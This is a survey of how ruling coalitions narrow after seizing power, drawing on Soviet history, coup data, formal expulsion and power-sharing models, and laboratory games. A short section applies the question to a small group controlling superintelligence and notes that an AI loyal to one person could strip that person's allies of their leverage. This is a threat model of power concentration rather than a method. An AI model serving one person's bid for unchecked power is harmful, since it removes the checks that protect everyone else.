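# Purges and the narrowing of ruling coalitions after seizures of power

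## What it means for a ruling group to narrow

Seizing power usually takes a group, such as a party, a circle of officers, or a family with armed followers. Some of these groups rule together for decades. In others, the members dismiss, exile or kill one another until a single person rules. Historians and political scientists have studied this narrowing mostly in twentieth-century dictatorships.

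The best-known case is the Soviet Union. In June 1924, a few months after Lenin's death, the Communist Party's Central Committee elected seven full members to the Politburo, the small committee at the top of the party: Bukharin, Kamenev, Rykov, Stalin, Tomsky, Trotsky and Zinoviev. By the end of 1940, only Stalin was still alive. Rees (2004), in *The Nature of Stalin's Dictatorship*, compiled the fates of the other six: the state executed Zinoviev and Kamenev in 1936 and Bukharin and Rykov in 1938, Tomsky killed himself in 1936 under threat of arrest and trial, and Soviet agents assassinated Trotsky in 1940.

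### Why rule begins with a group

A would-be ruler needs soldiers who will obey his orders and officials who will carry out his decrees, and he usually needs some popular support as well. Hardly anyone commands enough of these alone. Svolik starts from this premise in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) and argues that dictators share power because they must, with traditional elites, prominent party members or the generals in charge of repression. Even an heir needs such allies. Bashar al-Asad, who had trained as an eye doctor before he became president of Syria in July 2000, depended on a coalition that his father had put together for him from old comrades-in-arms, business elites and officials of the ruling Baath Party.

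Svolik defines the ruling coalition as the people who support a dictator and, jointly with him, hold enough power to keep the regime in place. The coalition is smaller than the government because it excludes ministers whose defection would not threaten the regime. It may also include people with no government post, such as a businessman or a provincial party boss.

In *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), Geddes, Wright and Frantz use the term "seizure group" for the people who oust the incumbent, together with their organised supporters. After a coup, these are the plotters and the part of the army that backs them. The first ruling coalition comes from the seizure group, but the membership of the two can then diverge as people die, quarrel or lose their posts. Often the group has planned little for what comes next. The officers who took over Mauritania in August 2008 acted quickly and efficiently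 but had apparently not decided who would sit on the new ruling council. In some coups, more than one plotter has assumed that he would be the leader.

The dispersal of resources that makes a ruling group necessary also gives its members leverage over the leader. In an army, many officers control weapons and troops, so their threat to oust a military dictator is credible and he has reason to consult them. Geddes and colleagues add that this holds only if the officers can also promise him their support in return. In a new or factionalised army they cannot, because their juniors may stage a coup regardless, so the dictator gains little by listening to them. High party officials can constrain a leader whose tenure depends on their backing. In monarchies, the ruler's brothers and uncles have leverage because they often run the main ministries and the security services.

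No member of the ruling group is guaranteed his share of power. In a dictatorship, no independent authority can enforce a bargain between the leader and his allies, and violence is always available as a last resort for settling disputes. Svolik traces most of what happens inside such regimes to these two facts. A founding member keeps his share of power only as long as he, or others on his behalf, can make it risky to take away.

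### The terms

In a purge, members of the ruling coalition remove another member by dismissal, exile, imprisonment or killing. Historians of communism also use the word for mass expulsions of ordinary party members, which may not affect the people at the top.

A ruling group narrows when fewer people can block or remove the leader, even if the number of people in office grows, as it did in the Soviet Politburo during Stalin's rise. The historian Siegelbaum, in *All Stalin's Men*, counts seven full members at Lenin's death, nine in 1927 after Trotsky's removal, and ten in both 1930 and 1934. Over the same decade, Stalin became powerful enough that the Politburo settled no important matter without him, and certainly none against his will.

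Narrowing is hard to observe. Seats are easy to count, but the power to block a leader becomes visible mainly when somebody tries to use it. A committee that always sides with its head may do so out of fear or because its members share his views. Dictatorships also make many decisions informally and in secret. Any date given for when a ruling group narrowed is therefore partly a judgement.

A junta is a committee of officers that rules after a coup. In Turkey, for example, General Kenan Evren and the rest of the high command took power in 1980 and governed through a National Security Council made up of the service chiefs and the commander of the gendarmerie. Collective leadership is a broader term for rule by any committee whose members can outvote or remove its head. Boix and Svolik (2009) observe that even dictatorships without a party or a legislature often keep a small ruling council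 that "may restrain the tyrannical tendencies of any single ruler". Such a council does not always have that power, so its existence alone does not show that leadership is collective.

Personalism is the degree to which power lies with the leader personally rather than with the party or army that installed him. A regime can therefore grow more personalist for years before any prominent member loses his post.

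### Offices in a communist party

Many of the best-documented cases come from communist parties, which used similar names for their offices. A party congress elects the Central Committee, a body of senior members, to direct the party until the next congress. The Central Committee elects the Politburo, a much smaller committee that makes the main decisions and in which only full members, not candidate members, can vote. In the Chinese party, the most senior Politburo members form a still smaller Standing Committee. The general secretary heads the party's central administration and, in both the Soviet Union and China, came to lead the party, although Mao ruled as chairman.

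In principle, this structure protects collective rule. The doctrine of democratic centralism held that party members elected all their officials and that higher bodies answered to lower ones, so the Central Committee could dismiss the Politburo. Under Stalin, 2,000 to 3,000 decisions a year were issued in the Politburo's name, but Rees asks whether it was a real centre of decision-making or a façade for Stalin's personal power.

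### Three ways to narrow

The most obvious way to narrow a ruling coalition is to remove some of its members. The political scientist Paine describes removal as a response to the danger of a coup, in which a ruler excludes partners he fears. This happened in Uganda in 1966, when the northern prime minister broke up a coalition that had shared power among several ethnic groups since independence. Removal narrows the coalition only if the vacancy stays empty or goes to someone who depends on the leader. If the dismissed man's successor has a following of his own, as many people can stop the leader as before. In Cameroon, Paul Biya, a southern Christian, inherited a multiregional and multiethnic coalition from the country's first president and soon began to concentrate power in his own small ethnic group. Geddes and colleagues regard the change as so thorough that they classify his government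 after 1983 as a new regime, although the succession had been peaceful.

A leader can also leave his colleagues in office but move the decisions elsewhere, which might be called sidelining. On 14 April 1937, on Stalin's initiative, the Politburo decided to create two standing commissions of five men each, one for secret business such as foreign policy and one for the economy. Stalin, Molotov and Kaganovich sat on both. Siegelbaum describes the commissions as inner circles that replaced the full Politburo over the next few years. Stanislav Kosior sat on neither commission but remained a full Politburo member until his arrest in May 1938.

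Sometimes the members of a committee never had power to lose. Until 1967 Kenneth Kaunda of Zambia personally chose the executive committee of his party, which ran the country. The party then held its first internal elections, the committee split along ethnic and regional lines, and Kaunda took control of it again. Geddes and colleagues conclude from this that, in general, members of a leadership group cannot limit a dictator who selects them.

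That rule explains why dilution works, where the leader keeps his old partners but adds so many dependants that the partners can no longer decide a vote. The membership lists in Rees show something like this in the Soviet party's leading body at the end of Stalin's life. In October 1952 a Presidium of 25 full members replaced the eleven-member Politburo. Nine of the eleven, including Stalin, kept full membership and now sat with sixteen others. In March 1953, immediately after Stalin's death, the Central Committee cut the Presidium to ten, eight of whom had been full members of the old Politburo. The lists don't show why Stalin enlarged the committee, but the survivors undid the change at the first opportunity, which suggests that they had seen it as a threat. Enlargement can also have the opposite effect if the newcomers bring troops or regions with them.

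The three methods differ in how easily the leader's allies can notice them. Svolik argues that formal rules about a committee's membership and jurisdiction help preserve power-sharing because everyone can tell when the leader breaks them. An arrest is hard to miss, but sidelining leaves the list of members unchanged and so gives the others less to rally against.

### Three ways it can end

Narrowing can end with a single dominant ruler whose allies can no longer credibly threaten him. Svolik calls this ruler an established autocrat, as distinct from a contested autocrat, who still has to fear his allies. Established autocrats tend to leave office for reasons that have little to do with their inner circle. For example, a foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein, and Stalin died after a stroke.

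Collective rule can also last, even as individual members change, as long as the group keeps the power to choose and dismiss its head. The Al Said family of Oman, in power since the 1740s, used that power in 1970, when Qabus bin Said ousted his father at the urging of the rest of the family and with British support. Turkey's generals also ruled as a group, but they planned their own exit and supervised an orderly return to civilian government, so they never had to hold together for long.

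The remaining outcome is overthrow, which may remove only the leader or the whole ruling group. Geddes and colleagues distinguish the two by who can govern afterwards. If one general from the military command council replaces another, the regime continues. They counted a new regime when Captain Thomas Sankara's dictatorship replaced Colonel Saye Zerbo's in Burkina Faso, because Sankara's faction was rooted in different ethnic groups.

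When a dictator falls by irregular means, members of his own regime are usually responsible. Svolik collected the 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 other than through natural death or a constitutional process such as an election or hereditary succession. In the 303 cases where the manner of their fall is clear, regime insiders removed 205 leaders, or 68 per cent. Popular uprisings removed 32, 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, 20 were assassinated, and foreign powers removed 16. The count can't be used to estimate how likely a leader is to subdue his allies, because it excludes dictators who died peacefully in office, and those are often the ones who had done so.

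Paine cites a much lower figure from Geddes and colleagues, who attribute 35 per cent of the collapses of authoritarian regimes since 1945 to successful coups. The two numbers are compatible because Svolik counts leaders and calls any forced removal by insiders a coup, while the lower figure counts whole regimes and includes only coups by the military.

A country can also pass through several of these outcomes. The Soviet Union had a collective leadership after Lenin, then Stalin's personal rule, then another collective leadership, and in 1964 Leonid Brezhnev and his colleagues removed Nikita Khrushchev. Estimates of how often ruling groups end in one-man rule therefore depend a good deal on the end date chosen for each case.

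### The question about superintelligence

The same question applies to any small group that might one day control superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, including strategy and weapons development. If a few people, perhaps the heads of a company or a government and their closest colleagues, controlled such an AI and it gave them enough power to rule, they might go on ruling together, or one of them might remove the rest. Past rulers needed human supporters, which gave their allies leverage over them. An AI loyal to one person might do the supporters' work, and that person's allies could then lose their leverage.

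No historical case settles this, but several kinds of evidence bear on parts of it. Formal models can establish what follows if members of a group can expel one another and nobody can enforce a promise, but not how often real groups meet those assumptions. Cross-national statistics can supply frequencies, but they rely on coders to judge from outside who could block whom. Case histories, especially those that draw on archives opened since 1991, show which allies a leader turned on first and why the others went along. These histories overrepresent leaders who prevailed, since Stalin and Mao attract historians partly because they won. Cases of collective leadership that lasted are needed to offset this bias, and their breakdowns are also informative.

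Like ruling groups, company founders start out few in number and fight over control, but courts enforce their contracts and the loser keeps his shares. If founders still push one another out, violence and the lack of an enforcer cannot fully explain why ruling groups narrow. If written agreements do keep founders together, a group in control of superintelligence would need something able to enforce its own agreements.

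## Models of groups whose members can eliminate one another

Suppose a group has just taken power, and any part of it that is strong enough can expel the rest. No outsider will intervene, and a conspirator's promise to spare his partners is not binding once the expulsion is over. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006), in *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, showed that such a group often will not shrink to one person. They published the model in 2008 under the title *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*.

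### A game of expulsion

Each member of the group has a weight, a number representing the troops, money, followers or other resources he can bring to a fight. Everyone knows all the weights, and a subgroup's strength is the sum of its members' weights. Any subgroup with more than half of the total weight can expel the others, who never return. The survivors can then expel one another by the same rule. When the expulsions stop, the remaining members divide a fixed prize in proportion to their weights. Each member therefore wants to be in the final group and wants its total weight to be as small as possible, since that makes his share larger.

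Jandoc and Juarez (2019), in *An Experimental Study of Self-Enforcing Coalitions*, set out the bargaining step by step. A randomly chosen member proposes a subgroup that includes himself and is strong enough to win. The others in the subgroup vote in turn, and everyone outside it counts as a no vote. If the yes votes carry more than half the weight, the outsiders are eliminated and the survivors repeat the procedure. If the vote fails, a randomly chosen member who has not yet made a proposal makes the next one. The group stays as it is if every proposal fails or if its members agree to keep everyone.

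A far-sighted member will not join an expulsion if he expects to be the next victim. His partners might promise to spare him, but the promise is not believable because nobody can enforce it, which is known as a commitment problem. Whether an expulsion happens therefore depends on whether those who carry it out would be safe from one another afterwards.

A coalition is self-enforcing if it contains no smaller group that is both strong enough to expel the rest and itself self-enforcing. Because the definition refers to itself, it is applied to the smallest groups first. A single person is self-enforcing because nobody else is left to expel him. A pair with unequal weights is not, because the stronger partner has more than half the weight and can expel the weaker. These results can be used to work out which groups of three are self-enforcing, then which groups of four, and so on.

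The group that remains at the end is called the ultimate ruling coalition. If the original group is self-enforcing, everybody stays. Otherwise, the survivors are the lightest self-enforcing subgroup with more than half of the original group's total weight. Its members all prefer it to any heavier alternative, and they are strong enough to impose it.

In a group of three members with weights of 3, 4 and 5, any two can expel the third. But if members 3 and 4 expelled 5, member 4 would then expel 3, so member 3 refuses. Members 3 and 4 each refuse a pact with 5 for the same reason. All three therefore survive, with 25, 33 and 42 per cent of the prize. In an older theory by the political scientist William Riker, winners admit no more partners than they need, so members 3 and 4 would expel 5 and divide the prize between them. That would require member 4 to promise not to expel 3 afterwards, which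 member 4 cannot credibly do.

Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, add a fourth member with a weight of 10. The total is now 22, so he cannot win alone. He could win with any one or two of the others, but they cannot safely ally with him because he outweighs any two of them combined and would expel them afterwards. The other three have a combined weight of 12, enough to expel him, and are safe with one another for the reasons just given. They expel him, and the weakest member's share rises from 14 to 25 per cent.

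Adding a fifth member with a weight of 20 would save member 10. The four weaker members together weigh 22 and could expel the newcomer, but member 10 would refuse to help because the other three would expel him next. No one can safely ally with member 20 either, because he outweighs any three of the others. All five therefore stay. Gehlbach and colleagues suggest thinking of member 20 as Stalin, and they report that the model's inventors saw member 10 as Lavrentii Beria, the Soviet security chief whose colleagues removed him a few months after Stalin's death in 1953.

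The parallel illustrates the logic but does not test it, since nobody measured these men's weights and the numbers were chosen to fit a known outcome. The model also fits Stalin poorly. If the Politburo could decide nothing against his will, as the historians cited earlier maintain, he outweighed all his colleagues combined, and in the model he would have eliminated them all. The model does not account for the ways subordinates are useful to a dominant ruler.

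### Groups of nearly equal members

The calculation is simplest when the members are almost equal in strength. A group of two then shrinks to one, because the slightly stronger member can expel the other. If the two were exactly equal, they would be deadlocked.

In a group of three nearly equal members, any two could expel the third, but no pair is self-enforcing because its stronger member could then expel the other. All three are therefore safe. A group of four falls to three, because any three can expel the fourth and are safe afterwards. A group of five also falls to three, since three members have about 60 per cent of the weight. In a group of six, some set of three has slightly more than half the weight and can expel the rest, so three remain.

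In a group of seven, three members are too few to win. Four, five or six could win, but none of those groups would be safe afterwards, so all seven stay. By the same reasoning, groups of eight to fourteen shrink to seven, and a group of fifteen is stable. The stable sizes are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, where each is one more than twice the previous size.

Members of these groups benefit from being slightly weaker than the others. Since the survivors want the least powerful coalition that is sufficient, a group of four expels its strongest member and a group of five expels its two strongest. Stable groups easily become unstable when their membership changes. If one of seven nearly equal rulers dies of natural causes, three of the remaining six can safely expel the other three. Adding an eighth ruler to the original seven also leads to an expulsion.

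The sequence of stable sizes holds only when the members are close to equal, as the stable group of five with weights from 3 to 20 shows. For three members, though, the exact weights hardly matter. Jandoc and Juarez note that all three survive unless one outweighs the other two together, or two hold exactly half the weight each and the third has none. Acemoglu and colleagues predicted from this that juntas of three should be more common than juntas of two.

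### When one member is left alone

Under majority rule with unequal weights, one person comes to rule a group alone only if he already has more weight than all the other members combined. He then needs no allies, and no coalition can win without him. With less than half the weight, he would need allies to win the first vote, and they can foresee that they will be expelled later.

The model makes one-man rule harder to explain. Under its assumptions, if the seven full members of the 1924 Politburo had been nearly equal in strength, all would have kept their seats. If one had already outweighed the other six combined, he would have removed them all at once. Far-sighted members in the model never carry out more than one round of expulsions, because nobody helps with a round that leads to his own removal. Leaders who remove their colleagues a few at a time, with help from some who are removed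 later, must be gaining strength as they go or exploiting allies who misjudge what will happen.

Requiring a larger majority does not reliably protect members from expulsion. If expelling one of members 3, 4 and 5 takes more than two-thirds of the weight, members 4 and 5 can expel member 3, because together they have three-quarters of the total. Neither then has more than two-thirds of what is left, so they are safe from each other. Under simple majority rule, member 3 was safe because member 5 could have expelled member 4 next, so member 4 had reason not to join in.

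In these models, stable rule by several people is a normal result even without courts or trust. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) cites supporting work by Newson and Trebbi, who argue that "winner-take-all" is a misleading description of leadership struggles in dictatorships, because in many such regimes several factions coexist and none can defeat the others. Egorov and Sonin also warn against treating a model with a handful of players as a description of an actual dictatorship, which consists of organisations and networks as well as individuals.

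### Elimination games in the laboratory

The prediction that three members will all survive depends on the weaker partner in any proposed pair foreseeing what comes next. Jandoc and Juarez tested whether people do this with 132 undergraduates at the University of Hawaii, in eleven sessions in 2014 and 2015. The students played in groups of three, with new partners drawn at random for each game. In every game the computer gave the players weights of 20, 35 and 45 and showed everyone all the weights. Each session had 14 or 15 games, and the first two were unpaid practice. The prize was $5 per game, except that the last game was worth $20 in three sessions and $50 in five others.

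No player could win alone at the start, but any two could eliminate the third. If all three stayed, the weakest player would get $1 of the $5 prize. If he joined the player with power 35 to eliminate the third, his share would rise to $1.82, but his partner could then eliminate him and take the whole prize. In theory, he should refuse to form the pair, and all three should share the prize every time.

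In practice, across all sessions, the full group of three never survived in more than half of the games in any round. In the first few rounds, at least half the games ended with a single winner. The players improved with experience, and the group of three survived in about 30 per cent of games three to eight and about 40 per cent of later ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

The weakest players often saw the danger, but not reliably. When they made the first proposal, they proposed keeping all three players 60 per cent of the time and a pair with the 35-weight player 34 per cent of the time. When a stronger player offered them a pair, about half accepted, which was enough to make the offer worthwhile. Players with a weight of 35 proposed a pair with the 20-weight player 73 per cent of the time. This had an expected payoff of $2.84, against $1.80 for proposing that everyone stay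 and zero for proposing a pair with the 45-weight player.

The stronger players were thus responding sensibly to the partners they had. As the weaker players learned, the reward for luring them fell. For a player with a weight of 45, the value of pairing with a player with a weight of 20 fell from $2.81 in the early games to $2.28 in the later ones, while the value of proposing to keep everyone rose from $1.05 to $1.65. Some games also ended with a pair intact, although the stronger partner could have taken everything. Jandoc and Juarez mention fairness and the hope of similar treatment in later games as possible reasons, but they did not distinguish these from simple error.

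The effect of higher stakes is less clear. All three players survived in 62 per cent of the final games worth $50, compared with 40 per cent of those worth $5 or $20. This difference was not statistically significant when whole sessions were compared, but a regression on individual games did show a positive effect of the $50 prize. Only 18 games were played for $50, and all three players survived no more often in the $20 games than in the $5 games, so the experiment is weak evidence that people think further ahead when more is at stake.

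Unlike members of a ruling group, these students knew every weight exactly and could try again a few minutes after being eliminated. A politician who misjudges his allies may not get a second chance, although he can learn from what happened to others. If about half of the weakest players mistakenly accept the offer even with these advantages, real groups probably narrow more often than the theory implies. However, politicians have more experience of intrigue than undergraduates and more time to think.

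Another experiment, *Too Big to Prevail*, examined the disadvantage of being strong. In standard coalition games, players fix the division of the prize when they form the coalition, but here a player could ask to renegotiate it afterwards. The results supported the prediction that players might avoid a partner who was "too strong". Such a partner could demand more once the coalition had formed, which gave others a reason to avoid them even without the threat of elimination.

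### Loosening the assumptions

Uncertainty about weights can cause expulsions that the model rules out. If, in the group of members 3, 4 and 5, member 3 wrongly believes he is stronger than 4, then each of them expects to defeat the other once 5 is expelled. Both therefore agree to the expulsion, and 3 learns of his mistake only after 5 is gone. Such mistakes are likely in a dictatorship, because an officer does not know how many of his men would follow him against a colleague until he gives the order. Surprise has a similar effect, because a conspirator who arrests his colleagues in their beds may win with far less than half of the group's strength.

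Fixed weights are an equally strong assumption. When members 3, 4 and 5 expel member 10, his strength vanishes in the model, but in practice his troops and offices usually go to somebody. If member 5 gained slightly more than a fifth of that strength and the others gained none, he would outweigh 3 and 4 together and could expel both. Members 3 and 4 should then hesitate before expelling the strongest member, and should at least agree beforehand on who gets his troops. Jandoc and Juarez have studied a version of the model in which power accumulates in this way. A leader's strength can also grow without any expulsion, as in the models in the next section.

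An outside patron that enforces promises or lends strength to one side may not make the group safer. If a foreign power guaranteed member 3's safety, he could join 4 in expelling 5 without fear, and the two would raise their shares to 43 and 57 per cent. Member 5 had been safe only because 3 and 4 could not rely on each other. An enforcer, whether a foreign army or an AI, therefore keeps the group together only if it protects every member.

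### Killing or sparing a defeated rival

The assumption that the expelled never return fits executions better than dismissals. An exiled rival may come back with an army, and a dismissed one may find new supporters. In Egorov and Sonin's *The Killing Game*, two contenders fight for a throne, and the winner decides whether to execute or spare the loser. A spared loser fights again in the next period, while an execution gives the winner an additional quiet period.

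A ruler deciding whether to execute a rival weighs a period of peace now against a greater chance of being killed if he later loses power to somebody else. The new ruler must decide whether it is safe to let him live, and can look at how he treated his own rival. A ruler who killed his rival is dangerous to spare because he might return to power and kill again, while one who showed mercy has a better claim to it.

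A reputation for killing gives the next winner a reason to kill, so Egorov and Sonin conclude that executions of predecessors should come in runs. Sparing predecessors can also continue from one ruler to the next, with each ruler doing so partly to improve his own chances of being spared. They also expect more killing when there are few potential contenders, probably because the death of one rival brings much more security when there are only two or three than when there are a dozen.

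This suggests that the first execution in a narrowing coalition does more than reduce the number of members. While the coalition only dismisses members who lose a quarrel, they can expect to live and have less reason to fight to the end. After one execution, losing is more dangerous for everyone, including the person who ordered it. In a later model, Egorov and Sonin examine how repression affects the ruler's choice of subordinates. Repression lowers the threat he faces but gives him more to lose, so he puts more emphasis on loyalty and less on competence. This leads to worse decisions, and in their account bad decisions and repression reinforce each other.

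The model fits repeated contests for a throne better than quarrels inside a committee. It also assumes that each contender knows the rules and expects further rounds. A ruler who believes his victory is final has no reason to worry about how a successor will treat him, so precedent no longer restrains him.

### Why leaders prefer replaceable supporters

In the game of expulsion, nobody can take an expelled member's place, but real leaders can recruit replacements. The effect of replacement is central to selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow presented in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader and could become one of his essential supporters. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support he needs to stay in office. In a one-party state,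 for example, the selectorate might be the party's members and the winning coalition a small circle of senior officials and officers.

The leader spends part of the state's revenue on public goods, which benefit everyone, and part on private rewards for his coalition, and he keeps the rest. Private rewards are a cheap way to buy the support of a small coalition because he divides them among few people. In a large coalition, the same money gives each supporter very little, so spending on public goods becomes the better way to keep them content. This is one reason a leader prefers a small coalition.

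The other reason is loyalty. A challenger must persuade some of the leader's supporters to defect, and he can promise them places in his own coalition. But he cannot commit to keeping them once he is in power, when he can replace them with people he likes better. A defector has roughly an even chance of a place in the new coalition if its ten members are drawn from a selectorate of twenty, but only about a one in a hundred chance if they are drawn from a thousand. When his chance is that low, he does best to stay with the leader who already includes him, and the leader can pay him less.

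Leaders want a small coalition and a large pool of possible replacements. Supporters may also like a small coalition, since they share its rewards with fewer people, but they want the pool kept small so that they are hard to replace. This helps explain why a leader might dismiss a powerful colleague and appoint an obscure official who knows that many others could do his job.

Gehlbach and colleagues class selectorate theory among models that take an institution as given and study how people behave under it. In its basic form, the sizes of the coalition and the selectorate are fixed, so the theory explains why a leader would want to narrow his coalition but not how he gets his existing partners to allow it. It also treats supporters as largely interchangeable, but a general whose troops will obey nobody else cannot be replaced by an ordinary party member. Members of ruling families have a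 similar protection, because posts go to relatives and a ruler cannot choose who his brothers and uncles are. A ruler who wants to escape his family's control has to build an army or an administration that outsiders can run.

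## Models of a leader taking power from his allies

In the game of expulsion, a member's strength never changes, so a leader who cannot remove his colleagues this year cannot remove them next year either. Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009) dropped that assumption. His dictator starts out dependent on a ruling coalition but can use his position to gain power at its expense, and the coalition can threaten a coup to deter him.

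### Gains that the allies only partly see

In each period the dictator decides whether to try for a little more power. The allies see an unclear sign of what he has done, and they either rebel or do nothing. The stronger he is, the more likely a rebellion is to fail. If he tries for more power and the allies do nothing, he begins the next period stronger.

Allies can't easily tell when a leader is taking power from them, because many of the moves that would help him do so also have an innocent explanation. A leader who puts his own man in charge of the security police may be after power, or he may just want a better police chief. The allies can't rebel at every suspicion, since they may be killed if they fail and may bring down a leader who was keeping his side of the bargain if they succeed. The leader could promise to stop taking power, but nobody can hold him to it. Gehlbach and colleagues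 attribute the dictator's gains in the model to this combination of imperfect information and commitment problems.

Invented figures can illustrate the allies' choice in a much simpler set-up than Svolik's. Suppose the allies together receive 50 a year from a leader who keeps to the bargain, and would receive only 20 from one they could no longer remove. A successful rebellion would restore the 50 under a new leader, and a failed one would leave them with nothing, so a rebellion that succeeds with probability q is worth 50q to them. If q is 65 per cent, rebelling is worth 32.5. That is less than 50, so they would not rebel against a leader who keeps to the bargain, but it is more than 20, so they would rebel to stop him becoming impossible to remove. Their threat is credible as long as 50q is greater than 20, or q is above 40 per cent.

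If every unpunished gain lowers q by ten percentage points, a rebellion is worth 27.5 after one gain, 22.5 after two and 17.5 after three. After the third, the allies may discover everything the leader has done and still do nothing, because submission is now worth more to them than rebellion. They would have rebelled over the third gain if they had seen it in time.

### Contested and established autocracy

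Svolik's model can produce either a contested or an established autocracy. A contested autocrat either restrains himself or gambles each time he tries to take more power, and he becomes established by winning enough of these gambles. Svolik uses the distinction to explain why some dictators last for months and others for decades, and why power becomes more concentrated over time in some dictatorships. The model implies that a leader's allies should be most dangerous to him early on, because the longer leaders have been in office, the larger the share who have escaped their allies' control.

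In his book, Svolik concludes that personal autocracy should be rare but systematic. It should be rare because the leader needs several gains in a row, and any of them could provoke a successful coup. It should still be systematic because the temptation and the secrecy are present in every dictatorship, so some leaders will succeed even without unusual ability. In the example above, if the allies have an even chance of noticing each attempt, one leader in eight makes all three gains unnoticed. If ten gains were needed, about one in a thousand would.

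However, personal rule is rare only if it takes many steps to reach, if the steps are easy to see, or if the fear of a coup keeps most leaders from trying. Suppose the allies in the example rebel whenever they notice an attempt, and the leader keeps trying regardless. They remove him about 52 per cent of the time, and he defeats their rebellion about 36 per cent of the time. If they can no longer remove him after he defeats them, nearly half of the leaders who persist become established autocrats.

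*And Then There Was One!* (2012), the book chapter that sets out this path, opens with Stalin's rise and quotes the historian Khlevniuk, who regards Stalin's rule as the only dictatorship in Soviet history and the rest as oligarchy. The Soviet case fits "rare but systematic" well, but one country with a handful of leaders would fit many other explanations too.

### Why the allies have to move together

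Unlike the allies in the example, who acted as one, real allies must each decide whether to risk moving against the ruler. Boix and Svolik model that decision in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*. In their model, the ruler controls a share of all the power in the country and needs some larger share to stay in office, so he recruits just enough allies to make up the difference. If he has 30 per cent and needs 60, he recruits allies who hold another 30. Everyone else together holds 70 per cent, so they could also form a coalition without him. Once his own share passes 40 per cent, the others hold less than 60 per cent and can no longer do so. Past 60 per cent, he needs no allies.

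While a rival coalition is possible, each ally compares the ruler's payment, b, with a challenger's offer, θ. A rebel receives θ if the rebellion succeeds and θ − r if it fails, where r is the ruler's punishment. An ally who stays loyal receives b if the ruler survives and nothing if he falls. The rebellion succeeds only if more than a fraction ρ* of the allies join it. Each ally has a slightly different private estimate of θ, because people in a dictatorship can discuss alternatives to the leader only in secret.

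These payoffs lead to a simple rule if the private estimates are close to the truth. An ally who is just undecided has no idea whether few or many of the others will join, so he treats every turnout as equally likely and puts the chance of failure at ρ*. Loyalty is then worth ρ*b to him and rebellion is worth θ − ρ*r. He rebels if

θ > ρ*(b + r).

Suppose that half the allies must join a challenger for him to succeed, that the ruler pays 20 and that the punishment is 40. A challenger must offer more than 30 to bring down a ruler who pays, but only more than 20 to bring down one who has stopped paying. A challenger who can offer 25 therefore threatens only a ruler who has stopped paying, which is what the allies want. But if the ruler grows so strong that nine-tenths of his allies would have to desert him, a challenger must offer more than 36 to bring him down even after he stops paying. The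 challenger who can offer 25 is then no threat, and the ruler can stop paying.

Each loss by the allies therefore makes another more likely, because every gain by the ruler leaves each ally less confident that the others would follow if he moved against the ruler. A larger number of powerful men in the coalition may not help. All of them benefit if somebody stops the ruler, but the first to move bears most of the danger, and in a large group each can hope that another will do it.

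### What a committee adds

Allies may also rebel by mistake. In Boix and Svolik's model, the regime sometimes has nothing to distribute, such as during an economic slump, and the ruler can falsely claim that this has happened. Suppose a real crisis comes one year in ten, and the ruler fakes one in a tenth of the other years. Then slightly more than half of the years in which the allies go unpaid are real crises, so allies who rebelled every time would be wrong more often than right. But if they never rebelled, the ruler could cheat as often as he liked.

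A politburo or governing council with regular meetings and settled rules reduces this problem. Its members see more of what the government has and does, so they can tell a bad year from a broken promise. The rules also make some violations obvious, such as a cancelled meeting or a decision taken without the members entitled to vote on it. The leader also benefits, because he is less likely to lose office over a misunderstanding. Boix and Svolik use this to explain why dictators often agree to institutions that restrict them.

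A committee can reveal that the leader has broken the agreement, but its members still need to be able to remove him by force. If the leader becomes much more powerful relative to his allies, he will abandon or ignore the committee. A committee is therefore most useful in the middle range of the balance of power, where the allies could win a rebellion but have trouble knowing when to start one. The later history of China's leadership committees is a test of whether rules can hold beyond that range.

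Boix and Svolik tested the argument with data on legislatures and dictators' time in office. They used the concentration of a country's exports and the end of the Cold War as rough indicators of a shift in power between rulers and allies, and both affected the existence of legislatures in the directions they expected. Leaders with legislatures also lasted longer and were less vulnerable to economic downturns. This evidence is indirect, because export concentration could affect a legislature for reasons unrelated to the ruler's allies, and a legislature may exist without restraining anyone. Between 80 and 90 per cent of dictatorships had at least one political party from 1950 to 1990, a period with many one-man regimes.

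A committee is useful to the allies largely because its members learn the same things at the same time, so a leader who wants more power has a reason to inform them separately. He might let one minister believe that he is the chosen successor, and warn another that a colleague is plotting against him. In terms of the rule above, he is trying to change each ally's estimate of what the others will do. While the allies share the same information, he is fairly safe from removal but has few chances to gain power. Dividing them creates such chances, but it also makes allies feel deceived or threatened, and he may lose everything if they find out what he told the others. An ambitious or frightened leader might take that risk, while a cautious one might settle for a long tenure with limited power.

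### When everyone can see the balance shifting

A leader can get into a fight with his allies even without secrecy. *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics* (Luo 2023) models a ruler who divides the spoils of government with an opposition, which can stand for the allies on whom he depends. Both sides know exactly how powerful he is, meaning how likely he is to win a fight between them. The loser of a fight gets nothing from then on. If the ruler's power is 40 per cent and the losses from fighting are small, a fight is worth about 60 per cent of all future spoils to the opposition. If his power rises to 80 per cent, a fight is worth only about 20 per cent to them, and he can cut their share accordingly. The opposition may therefore attack while he is still weak, even if he has treated them well so far.

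In Luo's model, the ruler can grab power only when the opposition is temporarily unable to fight, and those periods become more common as he grows stronger. His power has a physical limit set by factors outside his control, such as military technology, geography and logistics. Luo finds that if this limit is intermediate, the two sides can share power without any institution or outside enforcer. They settle on a permissible level of power below the physical limit, and the ruler stays within it because he knows the opposition will fight if he exceeds it.

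Such an arrangement is impossible when the physical limit is extremely high or low. If the limit is very high, the ruler presumably gains too much by breaking the agreement for any threat to deter him. If it is very low, the opposition has little to fear from further growth in his power and so little reason to fight it, which leaves him free to take what he can. A technology that let one person rule without human followers would raise the limit towards the range where sharing breaks down.

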